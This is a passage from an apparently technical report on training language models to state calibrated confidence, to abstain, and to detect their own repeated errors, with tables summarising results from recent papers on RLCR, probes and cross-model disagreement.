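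$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2 = 1 - (1-q)^2$$

and a wrong answer earns

$$\int_0^q (-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -q^2$$

These are exactly RLCR's rewards, so training with RLCR amounts to training for all these users at once. A different spread of thresholds would lead to a different reward.

Wu and colleagues first tried stating the threshold in each training prompt, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was. Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar problem. Having the model state its confidence avoids this problem, but a person or a program then has to apply the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this as a drawback and proposes a way to train models to follow a threshold in the prompt.

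### RLCR and ordinary reinforcement learning

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then states its confidence. For comparison, they trained models with a binary reward and asked them for a confidence only at test time.

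In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. (Researchers call it AUROC.)

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Correct | Calibration error | Brier score | Separation |
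|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 69% |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | Binary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 50% |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 68% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Binary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 47% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 67% |
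| Mathematics | Five other tests | Binary | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 52% |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 60% |

RLCR improved every measure of confidence and changed accuracy by little more than two points. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the stated confidence was still off by more than 20 points. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Removing the analysis raised RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model trained with a binary reward lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

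Whether RLCR reduces accuracy is still in dispute. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and found that RLCR was clearly less accurate than GRPO on AIME 2024. They prove that when a model is overconfident, the change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the change that most improves calibration. This is compatible with the $p^2$ result, which is about where the reward is highest, not how easily training gets there. Their method scores the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics tests, it was as accurate as GRPO and 4.3% more accurate than RLCR.

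Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later found no such loss when they trained the same model on mathematics in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The model's average accuracy across eight tests was 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with the method of Ma and colleagues, and 64.2% with a binary reward. Any loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the training setup.

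### A model that always says 70%

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful number. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and writes "70%" beside every answer. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is

$$0.7 \times (0.3)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7)^2 = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21$$

But nobody can use the number to find any of the 30 errors.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, describe the reverse case, a model that gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, but a cut-off at 85% catches every error. With 70 right answers out of 100, the two models have almost the same Brier score:

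| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Separation | Errors a cut-off can catch without losing a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 50% | 0 of 30 |
| 90% if right, 80% if wrong | 0.31 | 0.20 | 100% | 30 of 30 |

Plaut and colleagues found a milder version of the second pattern in 15 older chat models. They measured the probability each model assigned to its chosen letter on multiple-choice questions, not a confidence it wrote out. Most models gave probabilities above 95% even when they were right only 60% of the time. The probabilities still tended to be higher for right answers, especially in the more accurate models. Twenty questions with known answers were enough to choose a useful cut-off, so poor calibration is fairly easy to repair when the probabilities help separate right answers from wrong ones. A constant 70% can't be repaired,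 because it contains no information about individual answers.

RLCR's results are less impressive by this standard. A model that got 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions right and wrote "62%" every time would have a Brier score of about 0.235. The model trained with RLCR scored 0.21, and the one trained with the binary reward scored 0.37. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering the model's confidence overall, and only a little from telling right answers from wrong ones.

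The choice of test can also hide the problem. The model trained with a binary reward always stated confidence between 85% and 100%, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it got about 90% of the questions right. Even an informative confidence number doesn't prevent errors by itself. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

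### The moon question under RLCR

When all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, "a new moon", a binary reward scores them equally, so the model learns nothing. With RLCR it can still learn something, because a wrong answer gets $-q^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence. If seven attempts state 90% and one states 60%, the seven get −0.81 and the other gets −0.36. The less confident reply scores above the group's average, so training makes it more probable. Over many rounds, the stated confidence should fall towards the true success rate.

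This only works if the stated numbers vary, and often they hardly do. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from three recent open models and found that under 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%. The models gave the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones. Wang and colleagues also prove that the training signal for a particular number is at most proportional to how often the model already states it, so a model that almost never states 3% learns to do so very slowly. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

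Their remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the trainer replaces the confidence in each reply with a target

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{success rate on the question}) + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

If the model gets a question right half the time, the confidence target is 75% for a right answer and 25% for a wrong one. On the moon question, every reply would have a target of 0%. The model learns the confidence targets from all its replies but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it can learn to give "a new moon" low confidence without learning to argue for it. Most targets are exactly 0% or 100%, so the trainer also balances the data to make each target appear equally often.

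With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. Separation improved from 82% to 86% on mathematics, but only from 69% to 71% on general questions. Other papers change how the model gives its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) calculates the confidence from the probabilities of two particular tokens, so the result isn't limited to the few numbers a model tends to write.

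If the training works, the reply becomes "A new moon, with a 3% chance of being right", which comes close to a denial. It also doesn't make much sense, because the moon has eight named phases. If "new moon" has a 3% chance, the other seven share 97%, and at least one has nearly 14%. RLCR would reward that answer more, so a model with coherent probabilities would switch to another phase, quite possibly the right one. An obscure birthday is different, because with 365 possible dates even the best guess can have a chance below 1%. But models don't reliably have coherent probabilities. On tests unlike the training data, Damani and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR often gave competing answers to one question confidences that added up to more than 100%.

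RLCR also rewards a 3% guess only slightly more than "I don't know". If the guess is right 3% of the time, its average reward is $0.03^2 = 0.0009$, while an abstention that the grader marks wrong, with 0% confidence, gets 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave open which of the two a trainer should want. The guess has the advantage that a program can check it, and even if it goes unchecked, a reader can infer from "3%" that the answer is almost certainly something else. But a person may remember "a new moon" and forget the number.

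Low confidence can also slow down learning of the right answer. If the model has learned to state 3% confidence whatever it answers, a lucky guess of "full moon" gets a reward of $1 - 0.97^2$, or about 0.06, where a binary reward would be 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would largely make up for this, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.

The best evidence about stated confidence when a model is mostly wrong comes from Wu and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with RLCR's reward on mathematics alone, then tested it on SimpleQA, where it got only about 6% of the factual questions right. Training raised separation from 56% to 70% and lowered the Brier score from 0.76 to 0.34. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over to new subjects. The improvement supports them, but the trained model's calibration error of 0.46 implies that it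 still stated about 50% confidence on average. Stating 6% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.05.

Training on similar questions may work better. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that confidence training made a model uncertain about wrong answers it had been confident in, and argues that the training strengthened a weak signal the model already had. If the model's internal state when it makes the moon error resembles its state when it knows an answer, there may be no such signal to strengthen.

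### Several answers with a probability each

A model could also list alternatives, such as "a new moon, 60%; a full moon, 30%; a first quarter, 10%". The reader then sees the right answer even though the model rates another as more likely. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one reply, with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score.

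On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the three answers included the right one 27% of the time, compared with 22% for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the confidences were worse, with a calibration error of 0.31 for the first answer, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was missing from the list more than 70% of the time. In one medical example it gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which left no room for any other illness.

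A list helps most when the right answer is among a few natural candidates, as with the phases of the moon, but three guesses at an obscure birthday are hardly better than one. On hard questions, the list also needs an entry for "something else", and the model wasn't trained to reserve any probability for it.

### Long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single confidence for the whole answer is of limited use. Wu and colleagues trained a model to state a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, using answer keys for only the final results. They combined the step confidences into one number and applied RLCR's reward to it.

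How they combined the confidence scores for the steps mattered. If a wrong solution has ten steps at 80% each, their product is about 11%, which is a sensible confidence for the whole solution, so the reward hardly penalises the overconfident steps. If the lowest score is used instead, the model has to give at least one step a low confidence, and it does best to choose the step most likely to be wrong. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the individual steps. Using the lowest score gave a separation of 79% between right and wrong steps, compared with 74% for the product and 62% before training. Confidence can also be scored part by part in factual writing. LoVeC, another method trained with reinforcement learning, adds a confidence score to each statement in a long answer, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*.

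### Doubt expressed in words

People usually say "probably" rather than "70%", and a model could do the same. Linguistic calibration trains a model to express doubt in long answers in a way that helps readers make better decisions. Words are easier to read than a number beside every sentence, but they are less precise. When Wang and colleagues had a model say "low", "medium" or "high" instead of giving a percentage, calibration error on mathematics rose from 0.09 to 0.16, and separation fell from 86% to 80%.

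Readers also have to understand the words as the model uses them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compared models' expressions of uncertainty with psychology findings on how people use them, and found that the same words stood for substantially different probabilities. It proposes estimating the probability each phrase stands for from how often a model's answers are right when it uses that phrase. This helps a program that reads the answers, but a person who sees "very likely" will still take it in the ordinary sense.

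A trainer can instead teach the model to express its confidence in words, using them as people understand them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to the model's confidence using a scale from a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues (2022) of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

Without such training, hedges are a poor guide to a model's uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models hedged little, tending instead to sound helpful and decisive, and used hedging words inconsistently. In one study, models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of their quality.

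An answer can faithfully express a model's uncertainty and still mislead. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* estimates that uncertainty by comparing each statement with other answers sampled from the same model. On the moon question, all the samples agree, so an unhedged "It's a new moon" would count as faithful even though it is wrong.

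## Can a model recognise the errors it makes every time?

To abstain on the moon question or state its confidence honestly, a model needs some signal that separates that question from questions it knows the answer to. The rewards described above encourage a model to use such a signal, but they can't create one.

### Ninety right answers and ten wrong ones

Suppose 100 questions look alike to a model. It always gets 90 of them right and always gets the other 10 wrong, but it can't detect any difference between the two groups, so it has to treat all 100 the same way. If it states confidence $q$ every time, its average Brier score is

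$$0.9(1-q)^2 + 0.1q^2 = 0.09 + (q-0.9)^2$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.9$. The model therefore does best by saying "90%" beside every answer, including the ten it always gets wrong, and it is then perfectly calibrated.

Abstaining doesn't solve the problem either. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering everything scores $90 - 3 \times 10 = 60$ and abstaining on everything scores 0. The model should therefore answer all 100 questions. Abstaining on everything scores better only if the penalty is above 9, and the model then gives up 90 right answers to avoid 10 errors. Sampling more replies won't help the model find those errors, because it repeats its answer to every question, right or wrong. A trainer can find them with the answer key, which the model doesn't have.

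An imperfect signal could still help. Suppose a detector flags a share $h$ of the errors and a share $f$ of the right answers. Abstaining on the flagged questions raises the score if

$$3 \times 10h > 90f, \quad \text{or} \quad h > 3f$$

so the detector has to flag errors at more than three times the rate of right answers. If only one question in 100 were wrong, it would have to flag errors at more than 33 times the rate. The better a model gets, the better its detector has to be.

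Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the measure called separation in the earlier results on stated confidence. Here it measures how often a detector ranks an error as more suspicious than a right answer, from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect detector. The table applies five detectors to the 100 questions, assuming that the suspicion scores for errors and for right answers form bell curves of equal width, and that the model abstains only where this raises its total. The three middle AUROC values come from experiments described below.

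| AUROC | Errors declined, of 10 | Right answers declined, of 90 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.69 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 0.79 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 65 |
| 0.92 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 75 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

### Sixteen identical wrong answers

Tan and colleagues measured how common self-consistent errors are and how well detectors find them. These are their counts for nine models on TriviaQA, using the 16-answer test described earlier:

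| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
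| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay level or increase as models grow, while other errors become much rarer. This slightly overstates the TriviaQA results, where Llama's self-consistent errors fell by a fifth between 8 and 70 billion parameters. But self-consistent errors made up a larger share of all errors with each increase in size in both model families, so any check that relies on disagreement will miss a larger proportion of a big model's mistakes. The exact counts depend on how answers are sampled. Tan and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely words and so repeat itself more.

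Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. But across five tests and two model sizes, reasoning reduced the share of problems that the model got wrong more often than not from about 37% to 14%.

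Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector. One averages the probabilities of the words in the answer. Another asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads off the probability it gives to "True". Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they spread over the groups. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labeled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes while processing the text. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

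| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe that learned from TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for agreement between samples. Right answers sometimes vary in wording or substance, so the errors look slightly safer than the right answers by this measure. The probe's drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is more informative because it doesn't follow from how these errors are defined. In the 100-question example, that drop roughly halves the number of errors the model can usefully avoid by declining to answer.

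### Asking a second model

Tan and colleagues get better results by bringing in another model. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe reads the second model's internal state. The cross-model probe mixes the two suspicion scores:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{other}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. It was chosen on separate questions, but setting it to 0.5 also worked well. With Qwen2.5 14B as the second model, the score for Llama's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87, and the score for its varying errors rose slightly.

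This works because two models rarely share the same self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues checked whether five other models also repeated the errors that Qwen2.5 7B made in every sample. The largest overlap was 29%, with the closely related Qwen2.5 14B on SciQ, and the smallest was 5%, with Llama 3.1 70B on TriviaQA. So when one model always says "a new moon", another model's internal state will often be different.

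The second model may simply be able to answer the question correctly. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family left the score at 0.87, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.95. The cross-model probe is therefore a practical way to catch errors, but it provides little evidence about whether the first model could recognise them alone.

Overlap also looks much larger on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option exam questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same option 87% of the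 time. A majority vote of 15 models in that study got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Part of this difference comes from the tests. People who write multiple-choice questions often include the most tempting mistake, and models that can't answer the question tend to choose it. Tan and colleagues used open questions and counted an overlap only if the second model also repeated the error in every sample. Disagreement between models does seem to help identify errors in open-ended answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own answers were consistent, other models disagreed with it more if it was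 wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) needs no labels because it measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model.

A second model should help most with errors that only one model makes, and should help less with the belief that aluminium is the lightest structural metal, because most models will have been trained on the same blogs.

### What a model's internal state gives away

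A model's internal state can still help identify these errors. Across the four models and two data sets that Tan and colleagues tested, probes scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same data set, and between 0.69 and 0.79 when trained on the other one. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked less reliably, with scores from 0.53 to 0.75. The 100 questions that look exactly alike are therefore an extreme case. Real errors usually leave some trace in the model's internal state, and much of the dispute is about what that trace is.

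Some of it is there before the model starts to answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the internal state of six open models at the end of each question. They averaged these states over the questions a model went on to get right and over those it got wrong, and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

To score a new question, they measured how far its state lay along the direction $w$. They learned the direction from trivia questions alone, then compared it with a classifier that saw only the text of the question and with the confidence that the model stated. These are the AUROC scores for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

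| Test questions | Internal direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The internal direction carried over to new kinds of factual question much better than the text classifier did, so it picks up more than the wording of trivia questions. It was useless on school mathematics problems. The text classifier did slightly better than the internal direction on trivia for the other five models.

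Individual cases suggest that the direction mainly reflects how familiar the subject is. Some models replied "I don't know" without being prompted to, and those questions scored lowest. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein. A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored very high, even though Mistral put his birth ten years too late.

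Mathematics and code need their own probes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's success from its internal state before it begins to answer. On coding problems, the probes predicted whether a model would succeed in at least one of five attempts, which is close to predicting whether it reliably fails. They scored 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model that failed all five attempts on 86% of the problems, but only 0.69 for GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning setting.

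More reasoning also made the probe worse in mathematics. When GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning went from low to high, its accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, so the signal may have changed form rather than disappeared. Reasoning may also reverse what a signal indicates. In one of Althoubi's Qwen3 models, a high answer probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

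### Does a model know more about itself than another model does?

A probe can succeed because the question is hard for everyone, which would be useful but wouldn't mean that the model has special access to its own errors. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalized Correctness Models* that it has almost none. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from an exam question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama got about 78% of the exam questions right, so predicting success every time would have done as well as either model.

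Their other results are stronger evidence. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the material. Qwen3-8B also predicted its own errors better when they trained it on the past results of eight models than when they trained it only on its own (0.87 compared with 0.84), which would be unlikely if it were relying on self-knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found something similar in a different kind of model. The model's internal states early in a reply predicted whether the eventual answer would be right, but a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did about as well.

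Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, think these comparisons hide a real difference. When they compared three models in pairs, both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe on one model can therefore predict another model's errors just by predicting errors in the model it reads. When they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on a model's own internal state predicted its errors about 5% better than probes on the other model's state for factual questions, but no better for mathematics.

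Questions that one model repeatedly gets wrong and another gets right belong to this group, so this result leaves open the possibility that a model can recognise some errors that are specific to it. But the advantage is small, and all the probes did much worse on these questions than on the full set.

### Familiar subjects and wrong answers

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal states show whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true. This explanation fits most of these results. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". It may complete the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", because Obama and Chicago are so often mentioned together. Chicago is wrong, but the model recalls it in much the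 same way as it recalls a true fact about him.

To sort errors into these two kinds, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error associated if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

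The best probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of 0.93, but its score for associated errors was only 0.69. Using the probability of the answer instead gave scores of 0.86 and 0.49. A detector with a score of 0.69 would hardly be worth using, because in the 100-question example it would remove about one of the ten errors along with two or three right answers.

Associated errors were most common on famous subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, 14% of the model's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For those with the fewest readers, the figures were 1% and 94%. Anyone who tests a detector mainly on obscure facts will therefore overestimate how well it works on the subjects people usually ask about.

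Associated and unassociated errors don't correspond exactly to repeated and varying errors, because Cheang and colleagues took only one answer per question. But they found that the model concentrates its probability on a few answers when an error is associated and spreads it over many when the error is unassociated, so associated errors are more likely to repeat. A wrong answer about an obscure person's birthday is a typical unassociated error. The error on the moon question looks associated, since the training text about the moon's phases uses both "new moon" and "full moon" often.

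Tan and colleagues' probes scored rather higher than 0.69 on self-consistent errors. Their trivia and science questions cover a wide range of topics, and a probe can improve its score by learning which topics the model tends to get wrong. Cheang and colleagues' sentences follow a limited number of templates, so a probe can gain less this way.

Asking a model to check itself may have the same problem, because the model will often apply the same mistaken idea twice. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how often ten leading models applied a concept the same way when grading their own output as when writing it. Models that did so more often were also more prone to a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. A comparison of only ten models doesn't show that consistency causes the mistakes, but it gives some reason to doubt self-review.

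### Signals that never reach the answer

A model can also get a question reliably wrong when its internal state contains enough information to identify the right answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions that a model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts, even though a score computed from its internal state ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate.

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) examined errors on questions where the model demonstrably had that knowledge. Depending on the model, prompt and measure of certainty, between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers were given with high certainty.

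The clearest cases of a model ignoring its own signal involve unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems with missing information, such as an undefined operation. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" to such problems, but in the main test they did so only 17% to 54% of the time. Yet by the end of the reasoning, probes could usually tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. In more than half of the cases where a model got stuck on a problem, it correctly replied "I don't know" at some point when Liu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning to ask for an answer.

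They then monitored the internal signal and, when it appeared, nudged the model towards abstaining. For a small Llama-based model, correct abstentions rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62% to 61%. A model that won't abstain may therefore still have the signal. But unanswerable questions may be easier to recognise, so this result doesn't show whether a model can notice a repeated error.

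### Training a separate selector

If a model uses its own signals badly, a trainer can leave its answers unchanged and train a separate component to decide which ones to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested this with Qwen3-14B, which wrote four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. A program labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key. The researchers then trained a small add-on to the same model, the selector, to predict the label from the question and the answer. They used 500 more questions to convert the selector's scores into probabilities, and the system showed an answer only if its probability of being right exceeded the threshold $t$.

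For comparison, they asked the untrained model whether its answer was true and adjusted the result on the same 500 questions. Each right answer scored $1-t$, each wrong one $-t$ and each abstention 0. This is the earlier scoring rule on a different scale. The table averages coverage and score over thresholds of 65% and 85%, and calculates selective risk from the pooled answers at both thresholds.

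| Test | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Asking the model | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | Asking the model | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Either | Always abstaining | 0% | undefined | 0 |

On new TriviaQA questions, the selector showed more answers than the untrained model's check did, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the untrained model's check let through only two answers out of 2,000 and the selector showed about 21%. Using the same training labels only to rescale the untrained model's own judgment improved nothing. The selector had therefore learned to use new information about the questions or answers, rather than just correcting for overconfidence.

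On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the trained model did worse than if it had always abstained. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the untrained model did (0.79 compared with 0.65), but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that a predictor trained on exam questions ranked trivia answers as well as one trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031. What a model learns about its failures may therefore help it rank answers to new kinds of questions, even when correcting its probabilities requires new labels.

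Grading errors make the NQ-Open result less certain. A partial review of 150 replies found 40 that the program had wrongly marked as errors. After those corrections, the selector's score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to say that it did worse than always abstaining. The same program also labelled the training data, so the selector must have learned to reject some right answers. The experiment didn't separate repeated errors from varying ones, and the gains could have come entirely from obscure questions.

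### A general sense of weakness or a memorised list

Training a model on labels that mark its answers right or wrong could teach it to recognise where it is generally weak, or only to memorise the questions it has failed. The selector succeeded on new trivia questions, so it must have learned more than a list of past failures. For errors like the moon question, however, the evidence suggests that training teaches something closer to memorisation.

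In the nearest existing test, Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to answer 1,000 that it got right. The model then refused 82% of new questions that produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that produced associated errors. That was about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it could answer correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised refusals on new questions of that kind only to 33%. So learning to refuse obscure questions generalises, but most of what the model learned from associated errors seems to apply only to the questions it trained on.

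A better experiment would start with several thousand self-consistent errors whose answer keys people have checked. The trainer would match each one with nine questions that the model always gets right, on the same subject, about equally famous things, and with equally consistent answers. This removes the easy clues. The model would then learn to say "I don't know" to half of the errors and to keep answering their matched questions, with some subjects left out of training altogether. Its replies to three sets of test questions would show what it had learned:

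| What the labels taught | Trained questions, reworded | New errors, same subjects | New errors, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of questions | Abstains | Answers | Answers |
| Which subjects are weak | Abstains | Abstains, and also declines right answers | Answers |
| A general sense of its own errors | Abstains | Abstains, and keeps right answers | Abstains, and keeps right answers |

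A second copy of the model should learn from another model's errors instead of its own. If both copies did equally well, they would have learned from the labels which questions are hard for language models in general, as Xiao and colleagues would expect.

Right answers matter as much as errors in such a test. If a model gives nine right answers for every error and the threshold is 75%, declining 33% of new errors improves its score only if it declines fewer than 11% of the questions it would have got right.

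## Does training reward being right or sounding right?

An experiment like this needs an answer key that people have checked. Trainers often have no key, so they rely on a judge, either a person or another model, to pick the better of a model's replies. If all the replies are wrong and the judge can't tell, the judge still has to choose, and training strengthens whatever made the chosen reply look better.

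### Two wrong answers about the moon

Suppose a model gives these two replies to the moon question:

- "A new moon."
- "A new moon. The earth is in the middle, so the moon's sunlit side faces away from us and the moon looks dark."

The longer reply defends a wrong answer. When the earth is between the sun and the moon, the moon's sunlit side faces us. But someone who doesn't remember the geometry will probably prefer the longer reply because it gives a reason.

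Direct preference optimization trains on such a pair by reducing

$$-\log \mathrm{S}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ the other one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a copy from before training. The function $\mathrm{S}$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. A model writes from left to right, so the log probability of a reply splits into two parts:

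$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi(a \mid x) + \log \pi(e \mid x, a)$$

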